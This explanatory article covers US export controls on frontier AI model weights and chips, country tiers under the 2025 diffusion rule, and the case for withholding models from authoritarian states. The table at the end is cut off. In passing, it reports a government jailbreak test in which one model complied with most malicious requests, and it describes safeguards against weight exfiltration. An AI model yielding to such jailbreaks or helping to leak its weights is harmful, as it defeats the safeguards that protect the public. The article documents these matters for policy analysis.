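# Export controls on AI model weights and the sorting of countries into trusted and untrusted recipients

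## What crosses a border when an AI model is exported?

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country and who abroad may have them. They mostly cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States began to apply them to the advanced chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and in January 2025 it extended them to some AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for the controls, never enforced the 2025 rule, but in June 2026 it used a direct order to restrict two models made by the US company Anthropic. It formally repealed the 2025 rule in November 2026. China drafted its own rules the same year.

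Export controls on AI model weights are aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and usually depend on sorting countries into those that may receive a model and those that may not. A model can be sent abroad as a file, or people abroad can use it while the file stays in the exporting country, but legislators wrote export law mainly with shipments in mind.

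### Weights, and what it takes to run them

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of arithmetic operations on a user's input. Its developers first write the design, or architecture, which produces almost meaningless output until the model is trained. During training, they run large amounts of data through the program while an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the model weights, the numbers that set how heavily each operation counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the short-lived rule on models, explains why officials chose to control the weights and not the design. Architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, while producing a new set of weights takes another training run on a large cluster of advanced chips.

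The expensive process of training an AI model produces a file of weights. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place.

Running the model requires loading its weights into fast memory on specialised chips. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, five of them can hold the one-terabyte file, and a few more can hold the working data. These chips fit in one or two servers, whereas a frontier training cluster has tens of thousands of chips. Serving millions of people takes many such sets of servers. A shortage of chips therefore limits how widely a country can use a model it has obtained, but a small group with one good server, such as an intelligence service, can still use it.

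Most users of a frontier model never receive its weights. They have hosted access, which means that they use an app, or their software calls the model through an application programming interface (API), and the provider's computers run the model and return an answer. The provider can monitor its customers and close their accounts. Custody is possession of the weights themselves, and whoever has it can run the model unobserved, train it further and remove its safeguards. Closed-weight developers keep the weights and sell access, while open-weight developers publish the weights, giving custody to anyone who downloads them.

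### Routes abroad

The most direct way to export a model is to send the file. Officials acknowledged in the 2025 rule that US companies may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. The developer can decline to send the file, and the government can require a licence first. After delivery, they can rely only on contracts and the threat of penalties, because no outsider can confirm that a recipient has deleted every copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security saw some risk of theft or diversion (passing an item from an approved recipient to a forbidden one) even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls.

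Hosted access is far easier to stop. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border in this case as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". On 12 June 2026, BIS directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to tell its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Hoefer (2026) in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. A provider can end hosted access completely, though it may struggle to end it selectively. It also cannot recover what users have already taken away, such as finished software. Users can also train a rival model on the answers they collect, a technique called distillation.

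Exporting chips gives the recipient the means to build or run a model, but not the model itself. Unlike weights, chips are physical and nobody can copy them, so an exporting government can count them and withhold them. It cannot easily recover chips it has let go, but it can try to regulate how their owners use them, as the United States now does. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that, under the November 2026 rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the use of their computing power changes.

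That rule responded to a particular practice. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that in the mid-2020s companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Data centres went up in Malaysia and its neighbours to meet the demand. A provider can cut off a customer's access to computing power in a day, but a customer that has already trained a model keeps the weights.

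In the United States, a developer can take a model's weights outside export law by publishing them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, ordinary unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to control once someone has made it available to the public without restriction, for example by posting it on the internet. One model can therefore be controlled while a similar one is not, because only the first developer kept its weights secret. This exemption is a policy choice, and the same chapter contains exceptions to it. Files that let a machine tool produce a firearm frame remain under control after someone posts them online, and so does some encryption software. A government could write a similar exception for weights, but it would have to do so before the developer published them, because, as Reddie notes, nobody can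 practically contain their distribution afterward.

The developer and anyone else who stores the weights are the main defence against theft. Thieves ignore licence requirements, so export officials can act against theft only indirectly, by making good security a condition of holding the weights, as the 2025 rule did. Its drafters considered the danger greater for weights than for chips, because stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". The developer still has its own copy afterwards and may not notice the theft.

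### How an export rule works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular destination or person. Whether an exporter needs one may depend on the item, the destination, the end user or the end use, and most rules combine these. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on chips from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), uses all four. It requires a licence to send chips above a certain performance to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, five destinations where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Existing controls applied to end users with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The rule adds a control on the end use of supplying such companies with large amounts of remote computing power from a data centre anywhere. Data centres that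 only run recommendation systems for shops or social media are exempt.

*Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Holland & Knight, puts the limit for "large" at 12 million units of total processing performance, the BIS measure of a chip's computing power. In the 2025 regulations, a single chip entered the top control class at 4,800 units, so the limit equals 2,500 chips at that threshold, or fewer chips that are more powerful.

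When a company applies for a licence, officials follow a stated review policy. Under case-by-case review, which the November rule applies to these data centres, they weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, which the 2025 rule set for certain large quantities of chips, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. A licence exception is a standing permission to ship without an individual licence, provided the exporter meets the conditions.

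American-origin items remain subject to US export regulations wherever they are, as do some foreign products made with US technology. Sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and the sender may need US permission even if no American takes part. A change of end user or end use within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer, which may also need US permission.

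If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on US soil, the release counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing leaves the United States. The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* give the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain, who counts as British for this purpose even while visiting the United States. The rule doesn't cover US permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. The agency's reason for the rule is that working side by side in a laboratory is one of the most effective ways to pass on know-how.

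### The US country groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists countries in groups lettered A to E, which it uses to apply rules about destinations. The table is based on its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*.

| Group | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Columns A:1 to A:4 largely follow membership of four international regimes on arms and dual-use goods, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear supplies; A:5 and A:6 are further US lists | Canada and Japan (A:1 to A:5); Brazil (two columns) |
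| B | A broad list of most of the world's countries | Brazil, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia |
| C | Empty | None |
| D | Countries of concern over national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3) or missile technology (D:4), and countries under a US arms embargo (D:5) | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (all in D:5) |
| E | States that the US government lists as supporting terrorism, or places under a unilateral embargo | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria |

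Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* explains that a country's group mainly determines whether a licence exception is available, while for many items a separate table, the Commerce Country Chart, determines whether an exporter needs a licence. Individual rules can also refer to a group directly, as the chip controls do with D:5.

The groups overlap, with Israel and Taiwan appearing in both A and D. The groups also don't measure how a country governs itself. Hungary and Türkiye are marked in the same five A columns as Canada and Japan, and D:5 follows the State Department's list of arms embargoes.

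### One model, three users

Suppose a company in California has a closed-weight frontier model. A Canadian employee uses it in the office, a customer in Brazil uses it over the internet, and a data centre in Japan runs a copy for customers in Asia. Holland & Knight reports that the new rule deleted the entry for model weights, so no general US licence requirement has applied specifically to them since November 2026. But an order like the one of June 2026 can suddenly subject a particular model to controls, so the company still has to ask a different question about each user.

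For the Canadian employee, the company must first determine whether it has released anything. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for its researchers, explains that foreign nationality alone does not create a deemed export; the employee must receive controlled technology or source code. An employee who only types prompts sees the model's answers, and it is doubtful that these reveal either. The case for a release is much clearer when an engineer can read the training code or open the weights file. If there is a release, the company then asks whether it could send the same thing to Canada without a licence, which is likely for most items. The June order avoided these questions by covering every foreign national, including Canadians in California. Two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's own foreign employees in a letter, quoted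 by Reddie, that explicitly mentions deemed exports.

With the Brazilian customer, the more basic question is whether an export has taken place at all, because the weights have not moved. The drafters of the 2025 rule stated that it put no new restrictions on access through apps and APIs. BIS had also long advised that a company renting out computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice. The June order treated access to a hosted model as something BIS could control, but lawyers still dispute whether it can. If the customer instead orders advanced chips for its own building in São Paulo, there is clearly an export, and the seller needs a licence unless the customer or its parent is a US company and the seller files the required reports.

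Only the Japanese data centre involves an export in the old sense of sending the file out of the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security definitions, however, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it throughout and nobody deliberately stores it in a D:5 country. This exclusion suits a backup copy, but a working model normally needs its weights unencrypted in memory, and giving a foreign operator the means to read them can require the same permission as sending them unencrypted. Japan is an easy destination, and the 2025 rule placed it among the lowest-risk countries. Harder questions arise if the operator later forwards a copy to Singapore (a re-export) or gives the weights to another Japanese firm (an in-country transfer).

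The three arrangements also differ in what happens if the US government changes its mind. The company can revoke the employee's password, but the employee keeps what they have learned. It can close the Brazilian account the same day. If the Japanese operator holds the weights in readable form, the company can only ask the operator to delete them and hope that no other copy exists. Granting custody therefore requires a guess about how the recipient state will behave for as long as the model remains useful.

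## Why would anyone withhold frontier models from authoritarian states?

Most people who want to keep frontier models from certain countries have authoritarian states in mind, meaning states whose citizens cannot in practice remove their rulers through free and fair elections. They fear that such a government would use the models to gain a military edge, to repress its population more easily, or to make its rule permanent. These fears often appear together, but they rest on different premises and do not all justify the same restrictions.

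Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds all three. He warned in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could help authoritarian governments repress their citizens in ways that would be very hard to overthrow, and he made the case at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Anthropic sells closed-weight models and competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain from some of the restrictions he wants. The news site The Decoder noted in its report on the 2026 essay that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition.

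### The military argument

The military argument is that frontier models will strengthen a country's military so much that supplying them to a likely adversary amounts to arming it. Amodei expects AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he imagines 100 million of these geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

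So far the clearest evidence comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws on its own and combine them into an attack. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers need the same skill, so a government that got such a model first could break into systems whose owners did not yet know about the flaws.

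Anthropic also reports that China's People's Liberation Army has bought models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. These purchases show that the Chinese military wants such models, but also that it already has a domestic supplier. American companies can deny it only the lead their best models have over China's, which Anthropic estimated in May 2026 at several months or more.

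The military argument applies only to adversaries, and an authoritarian state can treat its own citizens brutally without threatening other countries. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the magazine Current Affairs, describes Amodei's reasoning as strange because he concedes that the Chinese people themselves are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression.

Amodei's ranking of the threats partly accounts for this. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because China combines strong AI developers with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of non-democratic countries that only host large data centres. A rule based on his list would therefore have to depend on what a country can do with AI as well as how it chooses its rulers.

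Critics reply that trying to shut a rival out could provoke the conflict that supporters hope to prevent. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that a strategy of democratic dominance in artificial general intelligence (AGI) would harm US national security, regardless of its ethics. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one state came close to building AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything, its rivals would have a reason to stop the project. They would be in danger if the state lost control of the system, and it could dictate terms to them if it kept control. They might begin with espionage, then corrupt the training run or attack the data centre's cooling system, and in the worst case bomb the building.

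Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They would mainly deny capable AI to terrorists and small pariah states, whose behaviour is too unpredictable for deterrence to work, and they advise superpowers against trying to be the only state that has it. They also doubt that a company could secure its weights against a superpower's spies without crippling itself, and write that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies.

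This prediction rests on an analogy and concerns bids for dominance. Declining to sell a current model to a foreign army is much milder and seems unlikely to provoke an air strike. But Amodei wants democracies to achieve a "predominance" in AI that would let them contain autocracies, and Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Those goals are much closer to what Hendrycks and his co-authors warn about.

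Anthropic argues that a close race is worse than one with a clear leader, because developers under pressure release models without enough testing and governments hesitate to regulate them. The case for withholding models depends largely on whether exclusion slows a country down or makes it try harder. Anthropic points out that Beijing began investing heavily in chips years before the American controls, so the controls did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency. They may still have strengthened it.

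### The repression argument

Rulers who want to suppress dissent need people to watch the population and carry out orders, but those people cost money and some refuse the worst orders. Amodei argues that AI would remove this limit on repression. A sufficiently capable system could read a country's electronic communications, list everyone who disagrees with the government, and detect pockets of opposition before they grow. It could also tailor propaganda to each person over months or years of conversation. The argument depends on AI being able to do much of the work of human enforcers, and on foreign frontier models adding something to the tools a government already has.

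*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Chinese police and other security agencies buy more facial recognition technology after unrest. The study counted 9,267 protests, public demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts for these agencies' purchases. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

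Unrest and purchases might both have risen for some other reason, such as local economic growth. The researchers therefore used protests elsewhere in China and weather that affects whether people gather, such as thunderstorms, to isolate differences in unrest that had little to do with local trends. This raised the estimated effect on purchases to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

It was harder to establish whether the equipment worked, because police bought it in the places most prone to protest. Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest broke out in different prefectures when the weather favoured it. Where security agencies had previously bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather increased unrest by about a quarter less. The reduction was about half for a similar increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together, while cameras alone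 did not reduce the effect. Purchases by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects better-run prefectures. The estimate is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

The same study partly supports the claim that AI can replace enforcers. A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits were desk officers. The software seems to have taken over some patrol work, but people still had to analyse its output. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI supplies part of the Chinese state's coercive power, but not that it is the main source of the country's political stability.

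Repression also helped the industry to grow. Firms that won a security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by the same economists, covers 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, collected from company announcements and news reports. China was the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country, with countries grouped by Polity score, which rates how democratic a country's institutions are.

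| Source of imports | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies imported more surveillance technology in total, but China supplied about 9% of their deals, compared with 26% of the deals of weak democracies and autocracies. Some pairs of countries trade more advanced goods of every kind, so Beraja and colleagues also compared these sales with trade in other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics. China's surveillance exports still went disproportionately to weak democracies and autocracies, while American exports showed no detectable bias towards either group. The data depend on what firms choose to announce, and American firms may not announce sales to embarrassing customers, but leaving the United States out of the comparison made little difference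 to the results.

Weak democracies and autocracies were especially likely to buy surveillance systems from China in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. Mature democracies that bought similar Chinese systems showed no such decline in the quality of their elections. This contrast is some of the best evidence for treating countries differently according to how they are governed. It doesn't prove that the purchases caused the decline, because a ruler consolidating power would probably buy surveillance equipment and weaken the courts in the same years.

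The findings about demand probably apply best to frontier models. Police who buy facial recognition after a protest are looking for means of control, and they would have reason to want a model that can read messages too. The size of the effect may differ. Facial recognition only identifies people on camera, whereas a general-purpose model can analyse what they write and say, which could make it far more useful to a security service. But citizens can use such a model as well, and Beraja and colleagues cite research in which earlier communication technologies, including social media, helped protest movements. The Chinese police also got their results with software from the 2010s, so much surveillance is evidently possible without a frontier model. A government that cannot get one from abroad may find an open-weight model good enough.

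Withholding models from an authoritarian state also harms the people whom supporters of exclusion most want to protect. Citizens of an authoritarian state did not choose their rulers, and a ban on the whole country cuts off its doctors and businesses along with its police. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) acknowledge in a newspaper commentary that even facial recognition can benefit consumers and firms, and they call for rules that let it spread without helping autocrats. The Brookings summary of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* proposes regulating AI trade like trade in other products with global externalities, which are effects on people who are not party to the sale.

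One such rule would deny access to security agencies but allow it for hospitals. It would be easier to enforce if recipients used a hosted model than if they held the weights themselves. The rule could fail because governments often procure surveillance technology through local firms, which is why Beraja and colleagues included sales to private companies in their count of surveillance deals.

### The argument from permanent power

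The most far-reaching fear is that a government could use AI to make itself impossible to remove. Dictatorships have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on crowds or officials changed sides. Amodei worries about a ruler who no longer needs soldiers or officials because armed drones and AI systems carry out orders. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise write that AI-driven surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime". A balance of power between countries would not be enough to prevent this because, as Amodei points out, several blocs could hold one another in check while each suppressed its own population, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

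To dominate other countries as well, such a regime would need a large and lasting lead. Amodei thinks this is possible because each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leading country may keep pulling away. He is less sure than some people that nuclear weapons would deter conquest, because powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He admits that these feats may be infeasible, but he considers the stakes too high to assume so.

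This argument rests on precaution, and the surveillance studies offer it little support. Weakening the link between weather and protest by a quarter falls far short of making a regime permanent. Still, a dictatorship that nobody could ever end would be so bad that even a small chance of it might justify expensive precautions. However, people can use a small chance of catastrophe to defend almost any restriction, including one that makes war more likely. The argument also depends on whether anyone can stop the people in command, so it applies to elected governments that escape the checks on their power, as Amodei accepts.

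The concern that AI could help a dictator rule permanently supports controls on chips and custody of model weights more clearly than a ban on hosted access. A dictator cannot safely depend on a service that a company in California can switch off. A government that holds the weights and enough chips does not face that risk, and it could get both by seizing a foreign company's data centre on its territory. Amodei lists such seizures as a danger in non-democratic countries with large data centres. He considers this less serious than the threat from China, because running a frontier model does not enable a country to develop better ones.

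### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's remedy is an alliance of democratic countries, which he called an "entente" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The alliance would use its lead in AI to gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) also urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI.

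*Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out the fullest version, which is partly a trade bloc and partly a defence pact. Members would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another against hostile uses of AI. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression at home. Like-minded democracies would join first, then other countries willing to meet the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world.

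On these terms, membership would depend on whether a country accepted limits on surveillance, not on whether it was a full democracy. Amodei does not say who would judge whether a member had kept its promises. He also wants every country to keep full authority over its own affairs, which would make a ruling against a member hard to enforce.

Countries outside the coalition would be subject to restrictions they had no say in. The Chinese government objects to such arrangements. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI development. When the United States issued its rule on chips and model weights in January 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of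 stretching the concept of national security too far and abusing export controls.

The objection's merit does not depend on who raises it, though Beijing has at least as much at stake as Anthropic and gives its own citizens no vote on how it uses AI. A small country with no part in the rivalry could have its hospitals' access to the best models depend on standards written in Washington and Brussels. The offer of membership is a fair answer only if the standards also bind the founders and countries that meet them are admitted.

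Exclusion could also make it harder to cooperate on safety, a serious drawback given the state of safety work in China. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. When testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic treats such figures as a reason to keep China behind, but they are also a reason to talk to Chinese developers, many of whose models are open-weight.

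Anthropic supports such talks and believes they will go best if the United States has a large lead. That may be so, since a government that is behind has more to gain from an agreement, but it could also refuse to negotiate if it feels cornered. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but makes an exception for biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks.

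The Cold War gives some grounds for more optimism. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that it still cooperated with both Moscow and Beijing on nuclear, chemical and biological arms out of self-preservation. After the Soviet collapse, it helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that Washington could now similarly encourage China to guard its AI chips, since neither government gains if terrorists get them.

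## How did the 2025 US diffusion rule sort countries?

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US government issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, to set which countries could hold the weights of a frontier model. The rule also covered advanced chips. A briefing by the law firm Steptoe, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, describes the rule's limits on model weights as the first export controls of their kind.

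The rule sorted countries into three groups, commonly known as tiers. The United States and 18 partners made up the top tier. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, such as China and Russia. Every other country was in the middle tier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's reasons for the rule overlap with the arguments for withholding models from authoritarian states. It cited a US intelligence assessment that AI models could support cyberattacks, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and assist mass surveillance. But it sorted countries largely by a narrower concern, that chips or weights would pass through them to countries in the bottom tier.

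### The models in entry 4E091

The rule added entry 4E091 to BIS's list of controlled items, covering the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS used computation as a stand-in for capability because the two tend to rise together, and because developers decide how much computation to use before training begins. BIS thought that controlling smaller models would achieve nothing because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. It expected the next generation, above 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

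The rule's technical notes show how to count operations for a simple network with N weights. Running one piece of training data through the network takes about 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. By this formula, training a model with one trillion weights reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion pieces of data, which for a language model are words or fragments of words.

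The total included fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, and some of the computation behind artificial training data. Suppose a developer spent 6 × 10^25 operations training a new model, and more than a tenth of that training used unpublished text from an older closed-weight model that had taken 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The developer would have had to add the two figures, giving 1.1 × 10^26, and then add the operations used to generate the text. Without this provision, a company could have passed much of a large model's ability to a smaller one while keeping the smaller one below the threshold.

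Computation is an imperfect measure of a model's capability. BIS observed that closed-weight developers had found private methods of getting more capability from the same computing power. A developer with good enough methods could build a model below the threshold that outperformed one above it. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

Published weights were exempt, however powerful the model. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that for the moment the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Its examples of who benefited included independent safety researchers and small companies that had built some of the best translation software on open-weight models. A company could also train a published model further and keep the new weights secret without coming under the control, as long as the extra training took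 no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the current threshold, whichever was higher.

The threshold could rise because BIS tied it to the best open-weight model. Officials would estimate how many operations it would take to match that model using the most efficient published methods. If the estimate exceeded 10^26, closed-weight models trained with fewer operations than the estimate would no longer be controlled. Better training methods could not bring the threshold back down.

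BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed-weight model when a better one was free to download. This was sensible, but it gave open-weight developers in every country some power over an American security rule. The entry didn't limit the comparison to American models, so a Chinese company could have exempted a large share of frontier US models from control by publishing a strong enough model of its own.

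### Who could hold the weights

The rule required a licence to send covered weights to any country, including Canada and Britain, but created an exception for favoured recipients called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulations, shows that for weights the exception depended mainly on where a company had its headquarters. A company based in the top tier could receive weights at home or in any middle-tier country if its ultimate parent was also based in the top tier. A company based elsewhere could not use the exception, even for a data centre in Tokyo or London. It had to apply for a licence, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

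BIS made the rule this strict partly because weights are easy to copy. It also judged that a single leak could cause extreme harm, since a terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's full abilities permanently.

The company's nationality mattered more than its employees'. A company based in a top-tier country did not need a licence to give its own permanent foreign staff access to the weights. An American developer could therefore let a Chinese engineer in California work on them without a licence. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, by contrast, initially covered every foreign national.

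Even favoured companies had to protect weights they stored abroad. Their data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services handling unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server areas could not have windows. Each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The operator could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a bottom-tier country.

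Other conditions dealt with theft over a network. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data, and limit how fast information could leave through every connection to them. A connection fast enough to leak the whole file of weights within six months could serve only narrow, reviewed purposes, such as answering users' queries. For a one-terabyte file, that speed is about 63 kilobytes, or roughly 10,000 English words, a second. A busy chatbot could exceed it just by answering its users, so its operator had to restrict what the connection could do as well as its speed.

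These conditions addressed theft and infiltration by outsiders, and were less suited to stopping a host government from taking the weights itself. The operator needed procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, but guard patrols offer little protection against the local army. BIS was therefore relying partly on the restraint of host governments in the countries where it allowed storage.

The control also applied to models that no American had helped to train. BIS treated a data centre abroad as a factory that produces weights, with the chips as its major components. If those chips were subject to US export law, so were the weights of any covered model trained on them. A French company that trained a large closed-weight model in Paris on such chips could have shared it with a German company under the exception. The French company would have needed a US licence to send the model to a Polish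 company, and BIS would presumptively have refused it.

### The 18 favoured countries

The top tier consisted of the United States and these partners:

- **Europe:** Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan
- **North America:** Canada

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two criteria for choosing the trusted countries. The government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in desirable ways. In the part of the rule on chips, BIS described these as uses that advance the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. In the part on weights, it mentioned only activities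 with significant economic benefits.

The diversion criterion is fairly clear, and outsiders could check parts of it by examining a country's export laws and its record of prosecuting smugglers. The ecosystem criterion is much harder to apply because it combines the state of a country's technology industry with a prediction about what its companies will do. BIS published no assessment of individual countries, so a Portuguese official could not have learned from the rule which criterion Portugal had failed or what it would have to change. The rule also set out no procedure for joining the 18 and no schedule for reviewing them.

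Neither criterion mentions elections, courts or civil liberties. The 18 partners are all democracies, but so are many countries that BIS left out, so democracy was at most one of several conditions. However, companies that wanted approval to run large data centres needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so, and they had to keep their chips from being used for censorship or unlawful surveillance. BIS thus made operators answerable for repression, although host governments would be the most likely to demand it.

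The middle tier contained most of the world's countries, among them Switzerland, Portugal, Poland, India, Israel, Brazil, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It included NATO members and countries with close military ties to Washington. A country's tier could not be predicted from the ordinary US country groups. Israel and Taiwan each belong to both groups A and D, but only Taiwan made the top tier. Hungary was left out of the top tier even though it has the same group markings as Canada and Japan, which were included.

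The list also split the European Union. Ten of its 27 members were in the top tier and 17 were not, including Austria, Portugal and every member state from the former Soviet bloc. The EU is a single market in which companies are supposed to operate across borders on equal terms. Under the rule, a German company could have stored a frontier model in Warsaw, but a Polish company would have faced a presumption of denial if it applied to store one in Berlin.

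One possible defence of this split is that although goods move freely inside the EU, national authorities enforce export controls and may differ in how well they do it. If BIS had evidence of such differences, it had a reason to treat members separately, but it published no such evidence.

### Caps on chips and approved data centres

The chip controls used the same tiers but left more room for negotiation. Their limits were set in units of total processing performance, which are easier to understand when converted to numbers of Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of the period with nearly 16,000 units each.

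Companies based in the top tier could buy advanced chips there without a licence after certifying, among other things, that they would not pass them on to outsiders. BIS kept its existing restrictions on the bottom tier. In the middle tier, a buyer could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. For larger orders, BIS would presume approval until a country had received about 50,000 in total between 2025 and 2027, then refuse further applications. A government that gave the US suitable security assurances could have its country's cap raised by up to 100%.

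Approved data-centre operators, which the rule called validated end users, were outside the country caps. There were two kinds:

- **Universal operators** had to be based in the top tier. With a single approval, they could build data centres anywhere except the bottom tier, but they could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power in the middle tier and no more than 7% in any one country there. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States.
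- **National operators** could be based in the top or middle tier and needed a separate approval for each country. Each company could install the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s per country at the start of 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027.

BIS set the national operators' limits so that their largest clusters would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind those needed to train the most advanced models. Middle-tier countries could therefore develop powerful AI, but BIS wanted frontier AI development to stay in the top tier. Approved operators also needed further permission to train a model covered by 4E091 in a middle-tier country.

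### A model stored in four countries

Suppose that in 2025 an American company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to store copies in Japan, Poland, the UAE and China so that customers there get faster answers. Entry 4E091 covers the model because its weights are unpublished and its training compute is well above the threshold of 10^26 operations. No known open-weight model is strong enough to have raised that threshold to 3 × 10^26.

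The company must then ask who will hold each copy. It could use its own data centre or hand the weights to a local firm.

| Place of storage | The American company's own data centre | A local company's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | No licence needed if the site meets the security conditions | No licence needed if the site meets the security conditions |
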